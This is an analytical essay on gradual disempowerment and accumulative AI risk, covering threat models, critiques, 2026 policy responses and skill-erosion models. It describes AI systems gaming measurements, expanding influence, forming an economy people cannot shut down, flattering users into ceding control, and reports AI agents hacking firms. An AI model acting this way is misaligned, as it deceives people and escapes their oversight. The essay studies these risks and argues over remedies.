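Kasirzadeh proposes two tiers of governance. For decisive risks, she wants centralised control like the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, including international monitoring of advanced AI development and coordinated emergency responses. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector, share their data and look for signs that the combined damage is nearing a threshold. She also calls for computer simulations of how the harms interact, which could help test her hypothesis.

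Bales conjectures that society should limit the concentration of power, which matters on all three of his routes, and protect its capacity to think and cooperate. He doesn't claim to have established that the risk is large enough to require either measure.

Douglas and Cotton-Barratt want people to spend less effort studying the final stage of a catastrophe and more catching problems while they are small. They also want to strengthen humanity's general ability to respond to threats, partly with new tools, because several problems may occur at once and nobody knows which will come first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to make society resilient to AI as "uneven and largely untested".

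Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop the equivalent of bank stress tests for social systems exposed to AI. She doubts that caution about each new AI system would be enough. One more use of AI in a hospital or a bank adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, so a regulator who judges that use on its own has good reason to allow it. A regulator who considered all the uses together might reach the opposite conclusion. Under the precautionary principle, regulators should avoid policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm, but that leaves open whether they should assess each use separately or all the uses together.

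## The case that human influence would fade because it is no longer needed

In the compounding model, society gets worse at dealing with danger, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which its institutions might get better at almost everything. A tax office run by AI could catch more fraud, and a company run by AI could earn more. They worry that such institutions would have less and less reason to do what people want, because they would no longer need people to work, fight or think for them. They call this gradual disempowerment, and it could happen without any AI system seeking power or anything breaking down.

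### Why institutions serve people now

People influence large institutions partly through explicit control, such as voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also serve people's interests because they depend on people's work, which Kulveit and colleagues call implicit alignment. A mining company that needs healthy miners has a reason to pay for a clinic, even if no law or customer demands one. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed".

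The argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures now produce results that broadly suit people, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. Explicit control and dependence on human work and thought keep them that way.
3. If they depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and their results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where they already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
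5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can worsen the others.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will lose the ability to command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

Most of the argument depends on the third claim, which is hard to test because no society has ever done without human labour. Some groups who don't work still fare well, such as pensioners in rich democracies, who are often politically powerful. But pensioners vote alongside relatives who still work, and their states depend on that work. Their position therefore shows that explicit control can protect a minority, but not that it could protect everyone.

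### The economy, culture and the state

Employers may replace people with AI because they will otherwise lose to competitors that do. A commenter in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the longer version of the paper, compares a company that spends $10,000 a month on one person and five AI workers with a rival that spends the same on ten AI workers. If the AI workers are as good as the person, investors will prefer the rival, which can cut its prices and take the first company's customers.

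Human skills may decline even before AI can do people's jobs. Training takes years to pay off, so Kulveit and colleagues expect spending on human skills to fall as soon as automation looks likely. Suppose a course costs $100,000 and raises a graduate's pay by $20,000 a year. It takes five years to pay for itself, so students who expect AI to take the job in four years won't enrol. If AI takes ten years instead, the profession will have been short of recruits for most of that time. The shortage gives employers another reason to automate, so the forecast helps to bring about the automation it predicts.

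The cultural part of the argument concerns beliefs, art, news and habits. Until now, every belief has needed living people to hold it and pass it on, so beliefs that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, advise and keep people company could spread ideas without this limit. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson criticises much of the argument but finds this point persuasive.

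States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues stress that a human bureaucracy can do only what people can think of and are willing to carry out. A soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd, and an official may quietly fail to enforce a cruel rule. A government with AI soldiers and officials wouldn't need the consent of human ones.

The nearest existing example is a rentier state, which gets its income from oil or another natural resource instead of from taxing its people's work. If oil pays for the army and the police, rulers have less need to bargain with citizens or educate them. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would be in a similar position. Researchers disagree about how much oil harms democracy, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But an oil state still needs people for most work other than producing oil, so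 the comparison may understate the effect of full automation.

In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine developed this comparison into what they call the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that economists associate with oil and minerals. They argue that companies and governments whose income comes from AI will lose their reason to invest in ordinary people. Companies would first stop hiring junior staff and then automate the more senior jobs. The people who own or control the AI could remain very powerful, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that even they could lose control.

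### A burden passed from one system to another

An obvious response to falling wages is for the state to redistribute money. To see how this might affect people's influence, suppose a country has an income of 100 units a year, of which 60 go to workers as wages and 40 to the owners of machines, land and other capital. The government taxes all income at 30%. AI then doubles the country's income but cuts wages to 20, and the government starts paying workers 30 units a year to make up for the lost wages.

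| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 60 |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 10% |
| Government payments to workers | 0 | 30 |
| Workers' income after tax and payments | 42 | 44 |
| Share of that income that comes from the government | 0% | 68% |

Workers end up slightly better off, and the government still has as much left for other purposes, so nobody has an obvious reason to complain. But a general strike, which would once have cost the government at least 18 of its 30 units of revenue, would now cost it about 6 of 60. If a later government halved the payments, workers would lose about a third of their income and have little to bargain with except their votes.

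This is relative disempowerment, in which people's share of resources or influence shrinks even though they may be getting richer. The workers' share of national income, after tax and payments, falls from 42% to 22%. In absolute disempowerment, people can do or get less than before, and in the extreme they can't get food or shelter. Relative losses can turn into absolute ones if people have to bid for land and energy against much richer AI-run companies.

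Redistribution therefore makes up for low wages by making people depend on the state. If the state then becomes less responsive, people have to rely on voting and protest, which work only if they can organise and get reliable information. Their influence then depends on culture, where AI may be producing most of what they read and watch. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Jan Kulveit compares this to a shell game in which the hard part of the problem is always under a different shell from the one being examined. Duvenaud expects people who live on state payments to become something like full-time activists, because persuading the government would be their only way to get ahead.

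The systems can also weaken one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that money on influencing laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more people. Davidson asks why the loops wouldn't work the other way, since all three systems start out fairly good for people and could keep one another that way. Wealthy citizens could pay for media that served them, and informed voters could protect their wealth. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition pushes all three systems away from serving people. This pressure explains how a decline might start, but nobody has measured whether the loops are strong enough to sustain it.

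### Christiano's and Critch's scenarios

The AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* is a precursor to this argument. In the first of its two parts, AI gets better at achieving whatever people can measure. It might reduce reported crime without reducing actual crime, or raise the value of people's investments without giving them more control over anything. The measurements look good while people gradually lose the ability to steer society. In the second part, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence and eventually cause a sudden breakdown. A commenter on the 2025 paper objected that it cites Christiano as if he thought sudden disempowerment unlikely, although half of his essay describes a version of it.

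In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse the process. Once people have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, he said, they have no other way to get it done, and the system they have created is powerful enough to stop them from taking the work back.

Also in 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web" of automated companies. Each company replaces its managers with AI to keep up with the others, and the companies increasingly trade among themselves. By the time people realise that this economy no longer serves them, it is too well defended and too closely tied to their basic needs to shut down. It keeps using up resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland, until people can't survive. Critch argued that competition among the companies could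 cause this without any of them intending it. The 2025 paper extended the idea from companies to culture and the state.

### Would loyal AI advisers warn people?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion of the paper that people with AI systems truly loyal to them could ask those systems what the current course would lead to. Shareholders, board members and politicians want to keep their power, so if their AI predicted that a way of running a company or a country would eventually leave them powerless, they would choose another. Greenblatt thinks this would work even if people acted selfishly and never coordinated, although he worries that a small group might use AI to take power from everyone else.

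One author replied with a simple model of two teams, each made up of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but insists that its people stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, he expects Team A to win and its people to lose control.

Greenblatt answered that loyal AI could seek power for B just as effectively and still let B's people decide what to do with it. Even if loyalty were hard to achieve, he thought the disadvantage would be temporary. In his example, A and B are AI companies, and either might be up to three months ahead. B spends a month on safety, with a 50% chance of success. B then finishes first in about a third of cases and succeeds in half of those, so people stay in charge in one case in six. They would stay in charge in one case in two if safety work took no time and always succeeded, so the loss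 is large, but it happens only once.

Much depends on whether he is right. Suppose two equally rich groups compete, and keeping people in charge slows one of them, so its wealth falls by 5% a year relative to the other's. Its share of their combined wealth would fall from 50% to about 26% after 20 years and 7% after 50. If it instead lost a third of its wealth once, its share would fall to 40% and stay there.

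People might also ignore good advice, or ask for something else. In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that satisfies unwise people's preferences won't make them wiser. If half the relevant leaders let their AI negotiate an end to a dangerous race and the other half refuse, the race continues. A loyal AI might also offer its owner a successor that would beat the competition but had only a 90% chance of being loyal. If the owner accepted ten such offers and the risks were independent, the chance that all ten successors were loyal would be about 35%.

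The authors also doubt that the most important AI systems will be loyal to individuals. They expect governments and companies to build AI that serves the institution, and they think presidents and chief executives already serve their institutions at least as much as they direct them. Davidson finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power this way without noticing. He guesses that total disempowerment with loyal AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from disloyal AI.

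### Would owners and voters keep their power?

Davidson's main economic objection is that people don't need wages to have income. They own the companies, land and machines, and AI could invest on their behalf. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, competition may drive those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because they are easy to copy, and governments can tax whatever is left. He accepts that this would make a small group very rich and leave most people with little.

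Kulveit replied that ownership is worth only as much as the state's willingness to enforce it, so owners' protection again depends on the state. Another participant added that workers who lose their savings can earn more money, but pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. Someone who lives entirely on investments faces the same risk as the pensioner.

People who owned nearly everything have sometimes lost power too. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud cites the English aristocracy, which owned the land but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution, and kings who became figureheads. A critic of this comparison notes that kings gave up power after revolutions or threats of revolution. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss. The aristocracy is the better example, though its members could still live very comfortably.

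Davidson similarly argues that although AI may produce most of what people read and watch, people with money will decide what sells. Kulveit objects that culture shapes what people want, and that anonymous writers with almost no money already influence some of the world's richest people. Another commenter says the French court read Voltaire although he attacked it, because nobody equally witty would defend it. AI could supply witty writers for every side, so people who wanted to keep control might have effective defenders even if they could fund only a small share of the material.

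Voters might also act before people lost too much influence. One author doubted this, because some politicians already leave harmful systems in place. A commenter was unconvinced and asked what would stop a politician from winning on a promise to feed people instead of building gold statues to AI gods. Davidson thinks that if the loss is gradual, people will have time to understand the problem and use AI to fix it, so he would leave much of the work until the problem starts to appear.

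These objections are stronger against absolute than relative disempowerment. Hungry people know that something is wrong, but the workers in the illustration were better off after AI than before. When Duvenaud's co-authors and others pressed him, Davidson agreed that AI advisers seem less likely to give enough warning of a future that is merely much worse than it could have been. He also wrote the best case he could for the paper's conclusion. In it, people use AI that flatters them, adopt beliefs that justify giving it more control, and dismiss the few who object. He found this story coherent and more convincing than he expected, but still unlikely.

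### Proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people have in each system, so that a decline could be noticed early. They suggest limiting AI's independence and its right to own property, and taxing AI profits to support people and pay for their continued participation. They would also strengthen human influence through faster democratic processes and AI delegates that represent people's interests. Their critics recommend something similar to these delegates. But Kulveit and colleagues write that no one has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* also says it is unclear what people could do if the risk is real.

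Davidson suggests giving everyone money from taxes on AI, with a legal requirement to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new government decision each year. This would turn the workers in the illustration above into owners. They would still need the state to protect their property, but taking away property is usually harder than cutting a payment.

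### A vortex or a rival species

Parts of this argument resemble an extinction vortex. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes people voluntarily granting AI more and more power "in a vicious cycle". Each loss of influence makes the next harder to resist, much as a small population becomes less able to recover with each animal it loses.

But the basic mechanism is competition, and biologists have a different model for a species that declines because a rival does better. Grey squirrels from North America have replaced red squirrels across most of England and Wales, partly by competing for food and partly by spreading a disease. A simple equation for competition alone is

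dN/dt = rN(1 − (N + C)/K)

As in the Allee equation, N is the number of animals, r is the growth constant and K is the carrying capacity. C is the number of native animals that would use as much of the habitat's resources as the rival does. If C is greater than K, the native population shrinks whatever its size. This can happen if the rival can survive on food too scarce to sustain the native species.

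With r = 0.1 a year, K = 1,000 and C = 1,200, the yearly change as a share of N compares with the earlier Allee example as follows:

| Animals (N) | Allee effect, no rival | Rival present | Rival removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | −1.8% | −2.8% | +9.2% |
| 40 | −5.8% | −2.4% | +9.6% |
| 20 | −7.8% | −2.2% | +9.8% |
| 10 | −8.9% | −2.1% | +9.9% |

The species in the Allee example is in a vortex because scarcity itself harms the animals, so their decline speeds up as they become scarce. The species with a rival can also disappear, but it is not in a vortex. Its decline slows slightly as its numbers fall, because the remaining animals compete less with one another, and even ten animals can recover if the rival is removed.

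Most of gradual disempowerment looks more like displacement by a rival. A worker who loses a job to AI may be as capable as ever, and if the AI stopped working, employers would need people again and people would regain much of their bargaining power. Christiano worries that nobody could switch it off, which would make the loss permanent even without an Allee effect. The comparison with red squirrels displaced by grey squirrels isn't exact, because people design AI and can claim part of what it produces.

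The loss of human skills fits the vortex better, because it would remain after the competition ended. If a country had trained few doctors for 20 years and then lost its medical AI, it would need human doctors immediately but have few people left to teach them.

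## The case that societies would push back and recover

A country running out of medical students might notice and pay people to train years before it could lose its medical AI. Sceptics about gradual catastrophe expect many such responses, and they think the scenarios end badly mainly because they omit these responses.

Jedlička makes this objection in the most detail, against Kasirzadeh and against Kulveit and colleagues. He blames technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Writers who extend present trends into the future also tend to assume that people's attitudes will stay the same while their lives change completely. Kulveit and colleagues mention the possibility of revolution but expect AI-equipped security forces to contain it.

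Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which an inventor opens a door and people then decide whether to go through it. He describes several social mechanisms that might affect their decision.

### How people might change course

People act on what they believe AI is doing, whether or not they are right. For example, they may be angry at AI over layoffs that bad management caused. Experts disagree widely about the technology, so the public hears several conflicting accounts, any of which could become the basis of a political movement.

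The next mechanism is mobilisation, in which people organise around such a belief. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Marx's analysis of industrial society gave workers' movements a cause and their opponents something to organise against. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to mobilise in response, and imagines "AI-loyalists" facing "anti-AI radicals".

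Early decisions can also fix a technology's course for a long time, an effect economists call path dependence. Britain's Parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks with the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than 20 incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make one of them standard. Choices about who may download AI models, or what developers train them to refuse, might have similarly lasting effects.

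Countries will also make different choices. The European Union has strong employment protection and might absorb job losses better than the United States, while China's Communist Party can restrict the technology and public discussion of it. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear. In ecological terms, he expects some patches to stay occupied, and these could help the others recover. But that works only if the countries that keep people in charge can compete with those that don't.

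The last mechanisms are psychological. In one cited experiment, children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. People who grow attached to AI may defend it. But people who feel that something threatens their freedom often try to win it back, a response psychologists call reactance.

Of these mechanisms, reactance and mobilisation can oppose a decline, but attachment to AI would make people less willing to restrict it, and path dependence would entrench bad decisions as well as good ones. The historical record is also mixed. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also warns of survivorship bias, because the societies that escaped earlier technological traps may have been lucky. Fagan and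 Holmes's sample has the opposite problem, because it contained only populations that died out.

His argument is therefore good evidence that the path would not be smooth. It is weaker evidence that people would end up in control.

### When expectation comes first

Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a point at which AI advances so far that it transforms everything. Jedlička proposes that a "social singularity" could come earlier, if people's expectation of very advanced AI provoked a response powerful enough to redirect the technology. Protests or delays alone wouldn't qualify. The expectation might then prove wrong because fear of advanced AI led people to stop it from being built. Or they might fail, and the technology would arrive after a damaging conflict.

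Events in September 2026 gave some support to the idea that societies would push back and recover. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, describes a month in which fears about safety took over public debate. One trigger was that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Another was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who predicted that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade".

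Expecting advanced AI can feed a reinforcing loop as well as a balancing one. In the same month, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. A government that believes this has a reason to speed up AI development, and its rivals then have a reason to do the same. A bitter conflict between loyalists and radicals could also damage a society's ability to coordinate, which it would need for an effective response.

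### Slow adoption as breathing space

Pushback is more likely to work if AI changes society slowly. The best-known argument that it will is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects, but over decades.

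They separate the invention of AI methods from the later steps of building products, adopting them and reorganising work around them. Electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Safety can also slow these later steps. The program AlphaZero took a few hours to master chess by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars needed more than two decades of practice because mistakes on real roads can kill people.

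Narayanan and Kapoor also have better examples of successful correction than the Luddites. American steamboat, meatpacking, mining and aviation companies once competed by skimping on safety, until regulators made them bear the costs. The self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival, Waymo, partly because Cruise lost its licence.

Those who doubt that societies would push back cite social media as a counterexample. A car crash has an obvious cause, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, and regulators have been slow to act. Societies seem to correct harm best when it is visible and people can trace it to a particular company, but a gradual loss of bargaining power across the whole economy is neither visible nor traceable to one company.

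In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare their concerns with Kasirzadeh's. They take inequality, concentrated power and the erosion of trust very seriously, but they consider such risks unlikely to be existential. They present this as part of a worldview and don't try to answer every counterargument.

They have since revised parts of that worldview. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they admitted they had been wrong to dismiss the feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast as a mere bias. New abilities now reach users at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Yet almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. In the guide, they also conceded that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in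 which AI systems build better AI systems.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, still defended the framework "unless and until" something of that kind happens. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were putting still more emphasis on reform in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They call existing institutions an important source of stability but say they need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose.

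Slow adoption also protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. Employers may take years to reorganise their offices around AI, but criminals can use it to attack hospitals immediately. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this difference in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) and argue for making targets harder to attack. When computer worms first spread across the internet, defenders were badly unprepared, and teenagers could bring down major websites. Society coped by paying people to report flaws, improving software and fixing bugs faster, without restricting access to computers.

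A related argument is that people would have many chances to stop the process. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote in the magazine Noema in 2023 that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and cables. They argued that AI could do without people only after someone had automated everything from mining to chipmaking, and that each major step would be a "natural checkpoint" for human intervention. But a checkpoint helps only if someone is willing to intervene, and Vredenburgh's example of the cautious regulator suggests that each step might look worthwhile on its own.

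### What the pushback of 2026 achieved

A reaction counts as balancing feedback only if it reduces the harm or the pressure causing it. A thermostat that switches on a broken heater reacts to the cold but doesn't warm the room.

There was plenty of reaction in the United States. In mid-September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. The next day, a coalition of campaign groups, ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, asked the Senate for binding safety standards. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they warned that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without such standards. But none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer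 had yet reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December, none of which had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast AI's abilities grow.

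The White House moved faster, and its "SI Force" gave developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to releases. If so, some correction was already under way, though an administration's policy is easier to reverse than a law.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida had done so in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* in Tech Policy Press. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users. Damages or court orders could change how the company designs chatbots, but they would do little for people who lose influence because employers no longer need them.

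Since 2 August, the European Commission has had legal powers to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover, The Next Web reported that month. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified the first test of those powers in October, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other firms. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the law covers the incidents, and that some think it exempts research. In December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

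On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. The companies would raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but objected that this measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. The companies had not reached an agreement by early December. The training slowdowns that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported are more direct evidence of correction, although a company can end its own slowdown at any time.

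Most of these responses followed hacking by AI agents or harm to chatbot users, where the damage was visible and people knew whom to blame. They are encouraging evidence that societies would respond to a failed takeover or a serious accident, but much weaker evidence that societies would respond to the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Whether the response weakens with the decline

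The main reply to the sceptics is that people have to push back through the same institutions that AI may be weakening. Some of the evidence comes from two of the sceptics, Kapoor and Narayanan, who want governments to make society more resilient but write that accumulated vetoes and procedures have "hobbled" the American state. They add that even measures with broad support, such as mandatory audits, had not yet led to concrete federal action when they wrote.

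Companies can also influence the rules meant to restrain them. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (October 2026) criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. He judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

An ecologist would ask whether the balancing response gets stronger or weaker as the decline continues. It gets stronger in a population short of food, but eventually fails in one with a strong Allee effect.

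Suppose, as an illustration, that AI removes a fixed number of percentage points of people's influence each year. In one society, people win back 10% of what they have lost each year. In another, people need their remaining influence to win any back, so each year they recover 10% of the loss multiplied by the share of influence they still have.

| Influence lost so far | Won back per year, steady response | Won back per year, weakening response |
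|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 30 points | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 50 points | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 70 points | 7.0 | 2.1 |
| 90 points | 9.0 | 0.9 |

If AI removes two points a year, the first society settles at a loss of 20 points and the second at about 28. These losses look similar, but a shock that pushed the second society's loss above about 72 points would send it into a decline it couldn't stop. If AI removes three points a year, the first society settles at a loss of 30 points, while the second never settles, because it can't recover more than 2.5 points a year. A law that cut AI's effect from three points a year to two would save the second society only if it took effect before the loss passed about 72 points.

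The two cases are hard to tell apart early on. In the second society, the response grows until people have lost half their influence and then shrinks, so the growing pushback of 2026 is consistent with both cases.

Strikes lose force as automation spreads, but opposition from voters could grow, because each person who loses a job to AI still has a vote and now has a reason to object. This is probably the sceptics' best argument, but it holds only if elections stay fair, voters can tell what is happening to them, and the government they elect can still act.

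Societies also have to respond in time. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt development almost at once, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, about two years after the summer of incidents that alarmed lawmakers. If AI's dangerous abilities doubled every six months, they would grow eightfold during those 18 months. Researchers could record the delay between each major incident and the first binding rule that addresses it. If the delay lengthened as the damage grew, the balancing response would be falling further behind.

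## Is there a point of no return, and would anyone see it coming?

A late response does permanent damage only if there is a point of no return. The gang and the society with a weakening response had one because of the numbers invented for them. In 2026 several researchers derived such thresholds from models of how people use AI, but these models track skill or shared knowledge rather than human influence as a whole. Even if one of the models is sound, its threshold applies to only one part of society's capacity, and other parts might make up for the loss.

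### When skill and delegation feed each other

Park and colleagues, who compared human skills to the genes of bacteria inside a host, start from three assumptions. Learning needs existing skill, since nobody learns calculus without algebra. It also needs practice, so people learn only from tasks they do themselves. And disuse causes forgetting. Together these give an equation for skill:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

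H is people's skill as a share of full competence, and D is the share of tasks they delegate to AI. The first term is learning, at a rate set by α, and the second is forgetting, at a rate set by β. The small number ε, usually 0.01, lets people relearn slowly from nothing, for example through schooling. A second equation describes delegation:

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

K is the AI's capability, where 1 is the level of a human expert. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate. γ sets the strength of the first motive and δ the strength of the second. People lose skill as they delegate, which widens the AI's lead and gives them a reason to delegate more.

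When K is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes. People either keep full skill and delegate nothing, or lose all skill and delegate everything. Once K reaches 1, only the second outcome is stable.

The paper's best-known figure, a lower threshold of about 0.85, comes from a simulation. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with some random variation between them, at 50 levels of AI capability (K), and ran each level 50 times. Average skill at the end stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They put the threshold where skill fell most steeply as K rose. When they varied the rates of learning and forgetting, the social pressure and the range of tasks AI could do, the threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.93.

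These runs don't show how much the threshold depends on the starting point. The simulated people begin with about 80% of full skill and delegate about 10% of their tasks. At a K of 0.85, without the random variation and with the paper's baseline values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5), the balance point between the two outcomes is 94% skill and 9% delegation, so a population that starts at 80% and 10% is on course for dependence from the start. According to the paper's supplement, people who start with 95% skill and 2% delegation keep nearly all their skill at every K below 1.

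The skill term has no Allee effect of its own, even though the H in the learning term means that people with less skill learn less. In an Allee effect, growth per head falls when the population is small, but here the equivalent, growth per unit of skill, is highest when skill is low. If people always delegate half their tasks, then with the baseline values a skill level of 80% shrinks by about 1% per time step, a level of 10% grows by about 1%, and both end up near 41%. A threshold appears only when low skill also leads people to delegate more, so the Allee effect comes from the two equations together.

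Park and colleagues describe the loss of skill as practically irreversible, and they write in their supplement that people with no skill left would need about 2,000 time steps without AI to regain half of it. That figure seems to ignore how learning speeds up as skill returns. Solving their equation with the same numbers gives about 92 steps. For comparison, people who delegated everything would take about 150 steps to lose 99% of their skill. In this model, the trap therefore lasts only as long as people have the AI and prefer it, which is closer to displacement by a rival species than to an extinction vortex.

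The evidence doesn't test the threshold either. Park and colleagues fitted the skill equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation. With three parameters, the equation accounted for 94.6% of the variation. A separate straight line for each country did slightly better but needed 30 parameters. But because they took delegation from the data, they didn't use the second equation, on which the threshold depends. ChatGPT came out only on 30 November 2022, so the scores also provide almost no evidence about generative AI. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their forgetting rates but not their threshold, which they call a "model-derived hypothesis".

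To estimate K, Park and colleagues divided AI models' scores on four professional and academic tests by human experts' scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 two years later. If the threshold were right and the tests were a fair measure, society would have crossed it more than three years ago. The researchers treat these values as upper bounds, because tests can overstate how well AI does real work. The model also assumes that people hand over whatever AI does better, but people still practise chess even though programs have beaten the best human players for decades.

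The simulations suggest two ways to protect skill. At a K of 0.90, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised their final skill from 0.16 to 0.31. In a separate set of runs, making the AI unavailable a quarter of the time raised it from 0.13 to 0.35. Even with these large improvements, people would keep only about a third of full skill.

### A threshold without the first assumption

In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) dropped the assumption that people need existing skill to learn. In this model, people who work without AI move towards full skill even if they start with none, and people who use AI gradually lose theirs. Each person occasionally looks at someone else and is more likely to copy them if that other person is doing better. An expert earns 1, and an AI user earns b regardless of skill.

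There are still two stable outcomes. A population of experts adopts AI only if b is above 1. A population of AI users gives it up only if b falls below about 0.32, because anyone who stops using AI starts with no skill and earns little until they relearn. Between those values, either population stays as it is. If people relearn twice as fast, the lower limit rises to 0.49.

How fast skills fade affects neither limit, but it affects how easily a population between them tips. When b is 0.6, the tipping point is 71% of people using AI if skills fade slowly and 48% if they fade four times as fast. These figures assume that people's skills have had time to adjust to their habits.

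Average skill was a poor guide to the outcome. Lambiotte compared populations that started with 70% of people using AI and an average skill of 60%. Everyone eventually gave up AI when nearly all the non-users were skilled, but everyone ended up using it when AI users held most of the skill. A non-user's skill counted about three times as much as an AI user's, because an AI user's skill keeps fading until they stop using AI.

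A temporary advantage can also have a permanent effect. Lambiotte raised b from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and then lowered it back to 0.6. If the increase lasted more than about 16 time units, the population stayed reliant on AI afterwards. If people reconsider their habits about once a week, that is about four months.

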